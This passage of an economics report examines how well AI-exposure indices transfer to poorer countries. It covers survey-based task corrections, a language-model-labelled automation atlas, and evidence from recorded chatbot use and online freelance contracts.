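| Sales workers | 30% | 0.0 | 40% | −0.3 |
| Manual workers | 30% | −1.2 | 40% | −1.3 |

The poorer country's average is 0.06 − 0.12 − 0.52 = −0.58. The gap has three parts:

- **Job mix:** Keep the US exposure scores and change only the shares of jobs. This gives (−0.2 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0) + (0.1 × −1.2) = −0.30.
- **Task content:** Keep the US shares and change only the exposure scores. This gives (0.4 × −0.6) + (0.3 × −0.3) + (0.3 × −0.1) = −0.36.
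- **Interaction:** Multiply each change in share by the change in exposure. This gives (−0.2 × −0.6) + (0.1 × −0.3) + (0.1 × −0.1) = +0.08.

The interaction is positive because the tasks of professionals differ most between the two countries, and the poorer country has relatively few professionals. The task-content part weights professionals by their 40% share of US jobs, which overstates the effect of that difference in a country where they hold 20% of jobs.

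Lewandowski and colleagues did this calculation for every surveyed country, then measured how much of the variation between countries each part explains. A part's share is its covariance with the total gap, divided by the variance of the total gap. Task content accounts for 78%, job mix for 31% and the interaction for −9%. The last share is negative because, as in the example, the interaction tends to reduce the gap in poorer countries. The paper's introduction gives 78% for task content and 22% for job mix, apparently because it counts the interaction as part of job mix.

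These shares are hard to reconcile with the increase from 0.5 to 0.8. If job mix alone puts the poorest countries 0.5 below the United States, it would seem to account for more than 60% of their gap. The difference may be partly because the 31% refers to variation across all 53 countries, many of which are rich and have a job mix much like the American one. Each measure is also in units of its own standard deviation, so 0.5 on one need not equal 0.5 on the other. The 78% is therefore not the share of a typical poor country's gap that comes from tasks.

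Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2022), in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum*, found a more even split. They studied tasks rather than AI exposure and compared 42 countries with the cross-country average, not the United States. One of their measures is non-routine analytical work, which combines reading with solving problems that take at least half an hour of thought. Workers do 0.448 standard deviations more of it in countries where income per person is 2.7 times as high (one log unit). Differences in tasks within occupations account for 0.266 of this (59%), job mix for 0.189 (42%) and the interaction for −0.007.

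Both studies left out farmers, so they probably understate how much of the gap comes from job mix, because farming has low exposure and employs far more people in poor countries than in rich ones. Within the non-farm economy, though, both studies found that task differences matter more than job mix, and that task differences are largest for managers, professionals and technicians.

### Matching job activities by their wording

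Job titles can mislead because the same job may involve different tasks in different countries. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Markets in Developing Countries*, Carbonero, Davies and colleagues (2021) note that a farmer in a developing country may spend much of their time on manual field labour, while an American farmer does more accounting. They developed a survey-based method that doesn't need a regression on American workers, and tried it on Laos and Viet Nam.

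Carbonero and colleagues started with 2,069 detailed work activities from O\*NET, which crowd workers in an earlier US study had rated for suitability for machine learning. They used a language model to measure how similar each activity's description was to each of 32 STEP questions about skills. The question about reading at work was most similar to "Receive information or instructions for performing work assignments" and least similar to "Drive passenger vehicles". They then gave each skill the average rating of all the activities, weighted by similarity, and each worker the average rating of the skills the worker used, weighted by how much the worker used them.

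Subsistence crop farming, the most common occupation in Laos, scored relatively low on suitability for machine learning. Common jobs in Viet Nam, such as shop sales and operating textile machines, scored higher. When the team instead gave each job the US rating for its title, they saw no clear pattern in either country and concluded that this simpler approach was too noisy to be useful.

The new scores may not be more accurate, even though they show a clearer pattern. The team noted that averaging over 2,069 activities greatly reduced the spread of scores within occupations. They had no data on AI use or job losses to test either set of scores. The ratings also date from 2018, before chatbots became common. Still, the comparison shows that basing scores on reported skills rather than job titles can change the results for a whole labour market.

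### Correcting the ILO–NASK scores

Gmyrek and colleagues used PIAAC and STEP to correct the ILO–NASK index in 46 countries. They measured four features of each occupation in each country: computer use, routine manual work, non-routine analytical work and non-routine interpersonal work, such as negotiating or advising. They fitted curves to the data from all the countries to relate these features to an occupation's ILO–NASK score. They then replaced each occupation's fixed score with the one the curves predict from its tasks in that country, and averaged the results for each country.

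Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell markedly in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. The adjusted scores follow national income much more closely than the original scores. Gmyrek and colleagues attribute the change to people in poorer countries doing less digital and analytical work than people with the same job titles in richer countries.

The correction changes a country's average score but does not give a new share of exposed jobs. Calculating that share would require sorting occupations into the four gradients again, which the researchers left to future studies of individual countries. Their estimate that 15% of jobs in low-income economies are exposed has therefore not been corrected for differences in tasks.

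They also examined seven countries where PIAAC has detailed occupation codes: Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The relationship between exposure and tasks was similar in all of them, although Chilean workers did more interpersonal work at every level of exposure. In low-exposure occupations, Poles used computers less than Belgians did, but the difference was smaller in more exposed occupations. All seven are high-income countries, so this suggests that fixed scores transfer fairly well between rich countries, but it provides little evidence that they transfer to poorer ones such as Ghana.

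### Old answers, missing answers and different questions

The evidence for poorer countries depends heavily on STEP, whose data are old. According to the World Bank, the surveys ran from March 2012 to August 2017 and targeted urban adults aged 15 to 64. The 12 that Lewandowski and colleagues used all date from 2012 to 2014.

Some surveys covered rural areas. According to the World Bank, the Laos survey sampled urban areas and rural areas with a road, and Sri Lanka's reserve sample alone had 36 rural and 24 urban divisions. But because the other countries have only urban data, both the ILO–World Bank team and Lewandowski and colleagues dropped skilled farm workers in every country. The surveys are therefore most informative about a minority of workers in countries where farming is the main source of work.

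Office work can change a lot in more than a decade. In 13 high-income countries with two rounds of PIAAC, Lewandowski and colleagues found that exposure rose between the 2010s and the early 2020s everywhere except Hungary. Most of the increase came from changes in tasks within occupations, and countries that started lower tended to rise more. If poorer countries have followed the same pattern, the gap of 0.8 may overstate the current difference. Caunedo and colleagues found no sign that countries' tasks converged between 2006 and 2015, but they held the task content of each occupation fixed, so they could not have detected convergence within occupations.

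STEP also has many missing answers. Caunedo and colleagues report that 63% of answers about reading at work are missing in Ghana, 56% in Sri Lanka and 38% on average across STEP countries, compared with less than 1% for PIAAC. How this biases the comparison depends on who did not answer. If people who rarely read at work were more likely to skip these questions, the remaining answers would overstate how much reading Ghanaian jobs involve, and the true gap with rich countries would be larger than the surveys show.

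Even complete answers are hard to compare. PIAAC respondents say how often they read professional journals, on a five-point scale from "never" to "every day", while STEP respondents answer a matching yes-or-no question about whether they read reports. STEP has no equivalent of PIAAC's two questions about planning one's activities and organising one's time, though both count heavily in the full formulas.

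Lewandowski and colleagues tested how much this matters by calculating scores twice, once with the most detailed questions available and once with only the questions and answers available in STEP. The two country rankings correlate at 0.69, so a country's position can depend quite strongly on which questionnaire its workers received. Workers in most of the poorer countries received the shorter one, so some of the gap between rich and poor countries may come from the questionnaires.

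### Computer use as both cause and ingredient

Lewandowski and colleagues also found that computer use explains 24% to 45% of the variation between countries, depending on which measure of development they include. Occupational structure explains about 19%, and education, literacy, age and sex together explain about 17%. They estimate that raising the share of workers who use computers from China's 58% to the US level of 75% would increase exposure by 0.10, or 15% of the difference between the two countries.

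The exposure score already includes digital work. The question about email is used in the formulas for 31 of the 35 abilities. In the version for STEP countries, answers about email, computers, spreadsheets and programming are used in all 35. A country where few people use computers will therefore tend to get a low exposure score whatever else its workers do. The relationship between computer use and exposure is partly real and partly a result of how the score is calculated. To separate the two, researchers could recalculate the score without the digital questions and see how much of the gap remains.

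The problem is worse in the correction by Gmyrek and colleagues. To avoid STEP's missing answers and different response scales, they adapted a method from Caunedo and colleagues. PIAAC and STEP ask about computer use at work in identical words, and almost everyone answered. In the PIAAC data, Gmyrek and colleagues estimated how each type of task relates to computer use:

task = *α* + *β* × computer use

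They then used this formula to predict the tasks of workers in the 15 STEP countries. All four features in their correction therefore come from the same answers about computers. The published formula has no term for occupation, so a manager and a porter in Accra who both work without a computer would get the same predicted amounts of reading, negotiating and physical work. A fall in Ghana's adjusted scores shows that Ghanaians use computers less at work, but it is not independent evidence that they do less analysis.

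Caunedo and colleagues had tested the method more carefully. They fitted a separate line for each broad occupation, so the link between tasks and computer use could differ between managers and porters. They also checked whether that link changes with national income. It often changed by a statistically significant amount, but allowing for this barely affected their predictions. Their predicted tasks also correlated strongly with workers' direct answers in STEP, except for manual tasks.

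These checks make the method more credible, but they don't fully settle whether it works in the poorest countries. The team estimated the link from PIAAC data, where the poorest country was Ecuador, with 20% of US income per person, compared with 8% for Ghana. The predictions could also be too low for every job in Ghana even if the correlation across occupations and countries is strong.

Gmyrek and colleagues say their results reinforce those of Lewandowski, Madoń and Park. The two studies use different exposure indices and statistical methods, but they share much of their survey data and both rely heavily on answers about digital work, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

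A clerk without a computer may get a low exposure score because she lacks equipment, rather than because her tasks are different. The score can still be a sensible short-term forecast, but her exposure could rise quickly if her employer buys a laptop, even if her job stays the same. Combining this correction with one for internet access could count the same missing technology twice. Gmyrek and colleagues kept the two separate.

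### Work done by phone and voice

The surveys come from a time when digital work mostly meant sitting at a computer. None of the 18 questions is about phones. In the STEP questions that Lewandowski and colleagues use, a telephone appears only in an example of work that is not physically demanding. Someone who takes orders by text message, sends voice notes to suppliers and checks prices on a smartphone could truthfully say that she uses no email, spreadsheets or programming languages, and might say she doesn't use a computer either.

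Speech is an even larger gap, because none of the 18 questions is about talking to customers. In AIOE, oral comprehension has an AI score of 0.67 and oral expression 0.64, so AI is about as relevant to them as to reading and writing. Lewandowski and colleagues predict both abilities from how often people give presentations, plan their own activities and use email. A cloth trader in Accra who bargains in three languages all day, but gives no presentations and sends no email, would score lower on oral ability than an office worker who does both and otherwise hardly speaks.

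In 2012 that error would have mattered little in practice, because few AI tools could follow her conversations. It matters more for tools that work by voice on an ordinary phone. With such tools, the task correction could correctly lower the scores of managers who do little office work but wrongly lower those of traders, receptionists and others who talk for a living. PIAAC partly remedies this, because its interviewers also ask how often people sell, negotiate and persuade. Gmyrek and colleagues include those answers in their measure of interpersonal work, but for Ghana they had to predict even these from computer use.

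## Using a language model to judge exposure country by country

Skills surveys can correct an exposure score for what people do at work, but they don't show whether local employers could run or afford the technology that would change that work. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Prashant Garg, Tommaso Crosta and Jasmin Baier had a language model make that judgement for each task in each country. Their October 2026 version covers 18,797 O\*NET tasks in 124 economies with about 99% of the world's population, for a total of 2.33 million labels.

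### What the model had to decide

For each label, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite received the same long instructions, a short task title and a country name. It got no local wages, electricity prices or figures on computer ownership, so any information it used about Burundi came from its training. The instructions were to consider ordinary workplaces around 2026 and ignore frontier firms, isolated pilots and custom systems that depend on donors.

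The model rated each task's exposure from 0 to 3. Level 0 means technology can't save labour on the task, and level 1 means it may help but employers would still need about as much labour. At level 2 technology could take over a meaningful part of the task, and at level 3 a large part. Only levels 2 and 3 count as exposed. A task gets one of these two ratings only if the technology is reliable and cheap enough that typical employers would use less labour, so the ratings take account of costs, which most exposure indices leave out.

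Before rating exposure, the model classified the main technology as one of five types: machines that do physical work, software that follows fixed rules, systems that transform information (such as translation), planning systems, and systems that predict or classify. For exposed tasks, it also labeled whether the technology would mostly replace workers, mostly help them, or could plausibly do either. Lastly, it labeled AI as central only if the automation would not work in essentially the same way without a trained model, which excludes payroll software with fixed rules. The Atlas therefore measures exposure to all kinds of automation, including AI.

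One task is recording production and test data for each batch of a food product. The model labelled it exposed in the Dominican Republic, on the grounds that digital business systems there can capture the data directly from machinery. It labelled the same task not exposed in South Sudan. Its explanation was that records there are still kept by hand or on paper and the digital infrastructure is missing. The model still labelled some tasks exposed in poor countries, such as calculating bills and commissions in Burundi, on the grounds that standard business software can already do this.

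### How much changes when the model is told the country

Garg and colleagues compared the model's labels for tasks in each country with its labels for the same tasks in the United States. In low-income economies, 43.2% of task-country pairs are exposed according to the US label but not the local one, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. About 57% of tasks count as exposed in North America and about 15% in the average low-income country, so applying US labels everywhere would overstate exposure in low-income countries nearly fourfold. Because both labels come from the same model, this gap doesn't measure the error relative to what firms actually do.

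The ranking of occupations changes less across countries than the level of their exposure scores. The rank correlation with the United States falls from 0.95 in the median high-income country to 0.76 in the median low-income one, and the average number of top-ten occupations shared with the United States falls from 7.0 to 4.6. Differences between occupations account for 48.8% of the variation in scores, and differences between countries account for 43.9%. The remaining 7.3% is specific to particular occupations in particular countries. Subtracting a suitable fixed amount from every score in a country would therefore reproduce most of the model's adjustments.

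The table gives the share of tasks exposed in some broad occupation groups.

| Occupation group | Low-income | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 56% | 78% | 88% | 92% |
| Computing professionals | 35% | 57% | 71% | 78% |
| Street sales and services | 16% | 33% | 45% | 57% |
| Farm and forestry labourers | 6% | 19% | 36% | 50% |
| Building trades | 4% | 13% | 25% | 35% |

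Clerks are the most exposed occupational group at every income level. The share of tasks exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Exposure depends heavily on income, but higher-income groups are not always more exposed. In the Middle East and North Africa, lower-middle-income countries average 48% and upper-middle-income ones 39%. These national figures are shares of American tasks, not of local jobs, and they count each task whether or not anyone in the country does it. Burundi's score, for example, includes securities trading. Weighting occupations by local employment in 91 countries changed some national figures noticeably, but rich countries remained more exposed than poor ones.

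Rule-based software accounts for more than half of exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. Physical machinery accounts for roughly 5% in low-income countries and 25% in high-income ones. AI is central to 6% of all tasks in low-income countries, compared with 43% in high-income ones. In low-income countries, 69% of billing clerks' tasks are exposed, but AI is central to only a tenth of those. For someone like the accounts clerk in Mali, then, the model rates ordinary accounting software as a much bigger influence than AI.

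Researchers could check this claim. Accounting software is not new, and by definition, typical employers would already find it worthwhile to use for exposed work. If most billing work in low-income countries is exposed, many employers should have cut clerks' hours or be doing so now. If they haven't, the exposure labels are probably too high, or something other than cost and reliability is stopping them.

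In low- and middle-income countries, women are more concentrated than men in industries where technology would mostly replace workers, while in high-income countries men are more concentrated in them, by 2.6 percentage points. Applying the rich-country result elsewhere would therefore get the direction of the gender gap wrong, although the low-income estimate is based on only four countries. When measured by occupation, women are more exposed to replacement than men in all four income groups.

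### Why the informality result reverses

Economies that are more informal have fewer exposed tasks, but a larger share of those exposed tasks are ones that technology would mostly replace. When Garg and colleagues adjusted for income per person across 92 countries, this second relationship reversed, and more informal economies had a smaller share of replacing tasks.

Four invented countries show how both can be true.

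| Country | Income | Workers in informal jobs | Exposed tasks that technology would mostly replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 90% | 46% |
| B | Low | 80% | 48% |
| C | High | 30% | 36% |
| D | High | 20% | 38% |

A straight line fitted through all four rises by 1.6 percentage points for every 10-point increase in informality. This happens because the two most informal countries are also the poor ones, and the poor ones have more replacing tasks. Within each income level, 10 more points of informality go with 2 *fewer* points of replacing tasks. The two slopes are related as follows:

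overall slope = slope at equal income + (*b* × *d*)

Here *b* is the change in the replacing share from low to high income at equal informality, and *d* is the change in income that goes with one more point of informality. With low income coded as 0 and high income as 1, *b* is −22 and *d* is about −0.016. Both are negative, so their product is positive. It outweighs the negative slope at equal income, giving a sum of −0.20 + 0.36 = 0.16.

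The real data have the same basic pattern. The replacing share of exposed tasks averages 44% in low-income sub-Saharan Africa and 37% in high-income Europe and Central Asia. But a much smaller share of tasks is exposed in the African group, so replacing tasks make up only about 7% of all tasks there, compared with 21% in the European and Central Asian group. "More substitution-heavy" therefore does not mean that poor countries face more replacement.

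Garg and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the reversed result but tested neither. Formal employment may make labour more expensive and so give firms more reason to replace it, or the financing and record-keeping that come with formalisation may make automation easier. The model judged each task once per country, so a task gets the same label in a registered company as at a roadside stall. The result therefore compares countries with more and less informal work, and can't show how exposed informal workers themselves are.

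### Checks against what firms and users do

Three comparisons test whether country-specific labels add anything to fixed scores.

| Outside evidence | Countries | Result | Poorer countries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank survey of the technology firms use | 12 | Prediction error 12.6% lower; lower in 11 countries | Two low-income, six lower-middle-income |
| Eurostat survey of firms' AI use | 23 | Prediction error 7.6% lower; lower in 19 countries | No low-income countries |
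| Use of Claude for the same activity | 95 | Standardised association of 0.02 for tasks and about 0.2 for broad activities | Only activities for which Anthropic publishes figures |

The World Bank survey is the most useful for poor countries. It records whether firms handle tasks such as payments and production by hand, with standard software or with advanced equipment. For each country, Garg and colleagues fitted a model on all the others and used it to predict the technology there. With country-specific scores, the share of variation explained rose from 35% to 50%. By the World Bank income groups that the Atlas uses, two of the countries are low-income (Burkina Faso and Ethiopia) and six are lower-middle-income (Bangladesh, Ghana, India, Kenya, Senegal and Viet Nam).

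This is a real improvement, but over a weak baseline. The model with fixed scores had no information about the country, not even its income, so adding almost any measure that distinguishes Ethiopia from South Korea would have improved it. Once the researchers removed the averages for each country, industry and business function, the remaining differences in the labels explained less than 0.1% of the variation. The survey supports the general level of the scores in each country, but provides almost no support for more specific claims, such as that Ethiopian food processing is unusually exposed for Ethiopia.

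The Eurostat comparison used a stronger baseline model, which already included an index of each country's readiness for AI. Adding the Atlas scores reduced the error from 11.7 to 10.8 percentage points. But the labels ranked industries within a country no better than labels borrowed from other countries typically did, and all the evidence comes from Europe.

Garg and colleagues tested whether an activity makes up a larger share of Claude use in countries where its label is higher. They found a positive link, but it is tiny for individual tasks. A task whose label is one standard deviation higher has a share of use only 0.02 standard deviations higher. The link is clearer for broad groups of activities, but the estimates became imprecise when the researchers gave more weight to heavily used activities. People in poor countries probably use Claude for a narrower range of work, which would leave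 many of their tasks out of the comparison.

Another comparison gives better evidence that the labels reflect more than national income. After adjustment for income, internet use and region, countries' scores correlate at 0.40 to 0.50 with the work-related share of their ChatGPT and Claude use. With the same adjustments, the correlations with total use are much weaker, and slightly negative for Claude. This pattern fits a measure built from work tasks, but it doesn't show which tasks the model labelled correctly.

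The timing of the tests also supports the Atlas. The introduction to the *Global Automation Atlas* of May 2026 lists the Eurostat comparison but not the World Bank survey or Claude use, and its exposed shares for South Sudan and China are the same as in October. The researchers therefore seem to have added harder tests without changing their labels to pass them.

### Local knowledge or received opinion

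A language model asked about South Sudan can only draw on what people have written about the country, and outsiders probably wrote much of it. The model may underestimate what firms there can do if these texts focus on war and missing infrastructure, or overestimate it if they include many announcements of digital projects. Even a confident explanation from the model could be just a summary of what people commonly believe about the country.

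Garg and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree because they share the same errors, so they rely on the outside comparisons. But a stereotype and an accurate judgement would often lead to the same answer, since firms in poor countries generally do use less advanced technology. The AI-related share of exposed tasks correlates at 0.92 with the logarithm of income per person. To distinguish knowledge from stereotype, a check has to show something that income does not already predict. The comparison with the work-related share of chatbot use does this, but the detailed comparisons by industry do not.

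The researchers ran two consistency tests on a version of the labels with no country named. In 75.1% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the original model on whether a task was exposed, and rewording the instructions left 84% to 89% of these labels unchanged. These results show how stable the labels are for a generic workplace, but they don't show whether two models would agree about a particular country, such as Chad.

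The model also wrote a short reason for each label. It tended to cite machinery, digital records and connected systems for exposed tasks, and local knowledge and personal trust for unexposed ones. For example, checking a land title is easier to automate where a formal registry exists than where it depends on knowing people in the local office. This pattern is plausible, and Garg and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses. The reasons are not independent evidence for the labels, because the same model wrote both.

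Comparisons between countries at similar income levels need particular caution. Statistics on income, schooling, internet use, investment and government quality together explain about 93% of the variation in average exposure between countries. After the researchers removed the average for each income group, the same statistics explained only 11% of the remaining variation. The rest could be local detail that national statistics miss or noise in the model's answers. Someone using the Atlas to compare two low-income neighbours has no good way to tell which.

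### The task list is still American

Garg and colleagues also concede that O\*NET can't capture all local variation in work, especially in informal or locally organised jobs. They recommend extending the task list and checking individual labels against local evidence. Until the list is extended, the model can judge whether an American billing task could be automated in Mali, but work that O\*NET doesn't describe gets no label. That probably includes the clerk's visits to farmers who promised to pay after the harvest.

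The Atlas therefore deals with only one of the main reasons an index may fail to transfer. It allows for missing equipment and different costs, but assumes that a clerk's job involves the same tasks everywhere. Survey-based corrections adjust for differences in tasks instead. Researchers who combined the two would again risk counting missing computers twice.

The missing tasks could bias the results in either direction. Much informal work involves bargaining, moving goods and dealing with people one knows, which may be hard to automate. But a trader who keeps accounts in her head might gain a lot from a tool that records spoken sales, and no American task quite describes what she does now.

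### Is augmentation spread evenly?

Gmyrek and colleagues at the ILO and the World Bank found that jobs AI could augment are spread fairly evenly between rich and poor countries, while jobs at risk of automation are concentrated in rich ones. The Atlas, by contrast, found that tasks where technology would mostly help workers make up about 1% of all tasks in low-income sub-Saharan Africa and 6% in high-income Europe and Central Asia. Including tasks where technology could either help or replace workers raises these shares to about 8% and 35%.

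Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies treat local conditions. Gmyrek and colleagues found an even distribution using fixed scores, before they corrected for internet access. The Atlas labels already reflect missing infrastructure. Both results can be right if many workers in poor countries have jobs that AI could help with but can't use it because of local conditions.

The studies also count different things. Gmyrek and colleagues considered only generative AI and weighted occupations by how many people work in them, while the Atlas includes robots and ordinary software and counts tasks from an American list. Their definitions of augmentation differ even more. In the ILO–NASK index, moderate, uneven automation scores indicate augmentation. Under the Atlas's instructions, technology that helps a worker counts as augmentation only if it also reduces the labour needed for the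 task.

Suppose a nurse in a rural clinic uses a chatbot to check diagnoses, and she spends as long with each patient but makes fewer mistakes. The Atlas instructions would put this at level 1, which does not count as exposed, although it could be one of the most valuable uses of AI in a poor country. The Atlas's figure for augmentation is low partly because of this definition, so it does not estimate how many workers AI could help.

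The ILO–World Bank figure is more useful for judging what better access might make possible, and the Atlas for judging what employers could do with current equipment. But neither is strong evidence on whether AI would replace workers or help them. Gmyrek and colleagues inferred this from automation scores. When GPT-5.4 mini repeated the Atlas labelling without country names, it chose the same answer as the model used for the Atlas for only 48.5% of exposed tasks.

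## Recorded AI use and job losses compared with the forecasts

Exposure scores are judgements about what AI could do. Researchers have now compared them with records of AI use and hiring to check whether people in highly exposed occupations use AI more and whether their jobs are the first to change.

### Which occupations use AI

In the World Bank's *From predictions to practice* (2026), Demombynes, Langbein and Weber compared AIOE scores with a sample of conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. Anthropic had sorted the conversations by O\*NET task, and the economists matched the tasks to occupations and countries. Use was mostly high in occupations with high scores and low in those with low scores. Information and communications technology (ICT) professionals ranked highest on both measures. Managers were the main exception, with high exposure but fairly low use, perhaps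 because they worry about confidentiality or have little time to experiment. The economists' first conclusion for policymakers is that "exposure indices work".

The evidence doesn't establish this for the poorest countries, because the economists had too few observations from low-income countries to include them. That shortage suggests that few people there use Claude, but it doesn't show which workers do.

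Use in middle-income countries is also concentrated in two fields, with ICT work accounting for 48% and teaching for 24%. Payroll clerks rank near the top of AIOE, so anyone relying on the index would have expected more use in ordinary offices. The comparison supports the broad split between desk work and manual work, but it gives much less support to the ranking of desk jobs, which matters more to a government deciding whom to retrain.

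These occupations describe the conversations and may not match the users' jobs. A pupil who asks Claude to explain photosynthesis could add to the total for teaching. Some of the 24% probably does come from teachers, since the economists cite evidence that more than half of teachers in many middle-income countries use AI. A grain trader's question will also be classified under the nearest American task, so this check can't reveal work that O\*NET doesn't describe.

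### A threefold gap in exposure, a 36-fold gap in use

The scores are much worse at predicting how much a country uses AI. The table's exposure figures come from the ILO's 2025 model, as cited by Gmyrek and colleagues. The ChatGPT figures are World Bank estimates based on website traffic in April 2025.

| Income group | Jobs exposed | Internet users who use ChatGPT | High-income exposure as a multiple | High-income use as a multiple |
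|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34% | nearly 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Upper-middle | 25% | 5.8% | 1.4 | 4 |
| Lower-middle | 20% | 4.7% | 1.7 | 5 |
| Low | 11% | 0.7% | 3.1 | 36 |

The figure for AI use in upper-middle-income countries is too low because the traffic data miss much of the use in China. All the ChatGPT percentages are shares of internet users, so a lack of internet access can't explain the gap. The World Bank attributes the gap partly to lower exposure and partly to firms and people being less ready to use AI productively.

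Other records give different ratios. Mahler and colleagues counted visits to ChatGPT instead of users, and found nearly 50 times as many per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones. They also report that Anthropic's usage scores, which adjust for working-age population, are a tenth as high in poorer countries as in high-income ones. In the November 2025 data, high-income countries used Claude about four times as much as middle-income ones. Microsoft, combining data from several AI services, estimates that fewer than 10% of working-age people use AI in most of sub-Saharan Africa. Each of these ratios is larger than the corresponding gap in exposure.

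Total traffic can make AI use in poorer countries look higher than use per person does. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), middle-income countries supplied over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, with Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam among the top users. But middle-income countries have most of the world's population, so their use per person is low. Low-income countries have about 9% of the world's people and supplied less than 1% of the traffic. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) still put their share of ChatGPT use below 1% in April 2026.

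### Chatbots in firms that keep paper records

For its 2026 report, the World Bank surveyed 3,813 formal firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States. All had at least five workers and were in manufacturing, construction or services. About 20% of firms in the six developing economies had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. The gap is mostly between larger firms. Among firms with 5 to 19 workers, the figures were 17% and 24%, while among larger firms they were 27% and 51%. The gap is also wide for more advanced uses, with 10% of firms in the six economies using AI agents or automating a workflow with AI, compared with 24% in the United States.

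In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their records mainly by hand use AI in some form, mostly chatbots on phones. Paper records evidently don't stop a firm from using AI, yet the survey-based corrections and the *Global Automation Atlas* treat a lack of computers or digital records as a sign of low exposure. Both could still be right about automation, because drafting a message to a customer is much easier than automating the accounts.

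The survey provides little evidence about the poorest workers. None of the six economies is low-income, and the sample excludes informal firms and firms with fewer than five workers. More than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

Recorded AI use can depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. In the World Bank's *How AI travels*, roughly half of firms surveyed in emerging Europe and Latin America reported integrating AI. Those firms were in the portfolio of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-investment arm, and firms that attract such an investor are unlikely to be typical.

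### Use that the records miss

Website traffic and AI companies' records miss several kinds of use that are probably more common in poor countries. The World Bank's ChatGPT estimates count internet addresses, so they may count one person as two users if that person uses ChatGPT on a laptop at work and a phone at home, and they count a family sharing one phone as a single user. A WhatsApp assistant built on a commercial model sends its requests from the developer's servers, so a question from a farmer in Mali may look like traffic from another country. A virtual private network, which routes a connection through a server elsewhere, has the same effect. Free, openly published models can run on a phone or a local server without sending any data to the company that made them.

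PROMPTS, a health service in Kenya, shows how large this hidden use might be. It answers mothers' questions by text message in Swahili, using a model adapted from Meta's open Llama and run on its own server. More than 3 million people have enrolled. By comparison, the traffic data record use by 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries, or about 1.2 million people (0.77 billion × 23% × 0.7%). The figures are not directly comparable, because Kenya is a lower-middle-income country and many of those enrolled may never ask a question.

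But unrecorded use is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The records would have to miss eleven of every twelve users in low-income countries, and none in rich ones, for the 36-fold difference in recorded use to shrink to the threefold difference in exposure.

### Online outsourcing after ChatGPT

Workers with clients abroad can lose jobs to AI that nobody around them uses. Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, looked for such losses in data from a large online freelance marketplace, covering more than 2,700 skills from January 2022 to December 2024. Most of the clients are in countries such as the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, and many of the freelancers are in South Asia. About 91% of transactions cross a border.

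The economists asked a GPT model how well generative AI could perform the tasks that each skill requires, on a scale from 0 to 1 and with minimal human input. They repeated the question 100 times for each skill and averaged the answers. They then compared how demand for more and less exposed skills changed after ChatGPT's release:

log(*y*) = skill effect + week effect + *β* × (after ChatGPT × exposure)

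*y* is the number or value of contracts for a skill in a given week. The skill effect removes permanent differences between skills, and the week effect removes changes that affected all skills equally. *β* then measures how much further demand fell for skills that AI could perform well.

Betai and Chen report that freelancers in developing countries had a 34% fall in the number of contracts and, in the paper's summary, a 43% fall in their value. These figures are close to what their estimates of *β* imply, which were −0.608 for number and −0.820 for value. At the average exposure of about 0.65, the implied fall in number is 1 − exp(−0.608 × 0.65), or 33%, and the same calculation gives 41% for value. They also give 53% for value in one place, apparently because they multiplied 0.820 by 0.65 and did not convert the result from logarithms. Gmyrek and colleagues cite larger falls from a 2025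 version of the study, 39% in positions and 48% in contract value.

These figures all compare a skill of average exposure with a hypothetical skill of zero exposure, so they do not mean that outsourcing to developing countries fell by a third or more. Even the lowest-rated skill, organising flash mobs, scores 0.13. In a more realistic comparison, the estimate implies that contracts for proofreading (0.91) fell by about 31% relative to those for feng shui (0.30). If clients moved some of their spending from exposed skills to others, total outsourcing fell by less than these comparisons suggest.

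ChatGPT may also not explain the whole difference. Technology companies cut back on hiring in 2022 and 2023, which would have hit programming, one of the most exposed skills, harder than most other skills. The week effect can't remove a shock that falls mainly on exposed skills.

Freelancers who stayed on the platform did better than the headline figures suggest. At average exposure, they had 37% fewer contracts, but the average contract was worth 41% more, and the net effect on them was statistically insignificant. The number of active workers fell by 35%, and the top 1% of workers gained a much larger share of jobs and earnings. The losses therefore fell largely on people who stopped getting contracts, and the marketplace has no record of what they earned afterwards. Many freelancers have no social insurance or labour protection, so this is some of the closest available evidence on informal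 work. But these freelancers are unusual among informal workers because they all work online and most work in English.

### Does AI favour cheaper workers abroad?

Betai and Chen found no effect on freelancers in developed countries. If the cause elsewhere is that clients now do the work with AI, it's not obvious why freelancers in rich countries would be unaffected. They may do more complex work, or have clients who value having a freelancer in the same country.

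Other research on freelancers has mixed results. An early study, *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023), found that translators lost work after ChatGPT's release whether or not they were in the United States, but American web developers gained more than those elsewhere. *Levelling the playing field*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that non-native English speakers lost 1.5% fewer jobs than native speakers, and their total earnings improved by 5.5% relative to native speakers' earnings. Fluent non-native speakers also made significantly more connections with clients in high-income countries. AI can improve a Bangladeshi freelancer's English, which removes one reason for clients to pay more for a British freelancer.

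Employers may then care more about price. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) used contracts from Upwork, another freelance marketplace, to show that after ChatGPT's release, workers' hourly rates became a stronger predictor of hiring in the more exposed job categories, and their backgrounds a weaker one. Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025) found in experiments with American and South African workers that generative AI made foreign remote workers more interchangeable with domestic ones.

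Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes a pronounced increase in freelancers bidding for software and data work, particularly from outside the United States. This could bring more work to poor countries, but it could also push down pay there, because a freelancer in Nairobi may gain access to American clients at the same time as thousands of new competitors.

### Call centres and programmers

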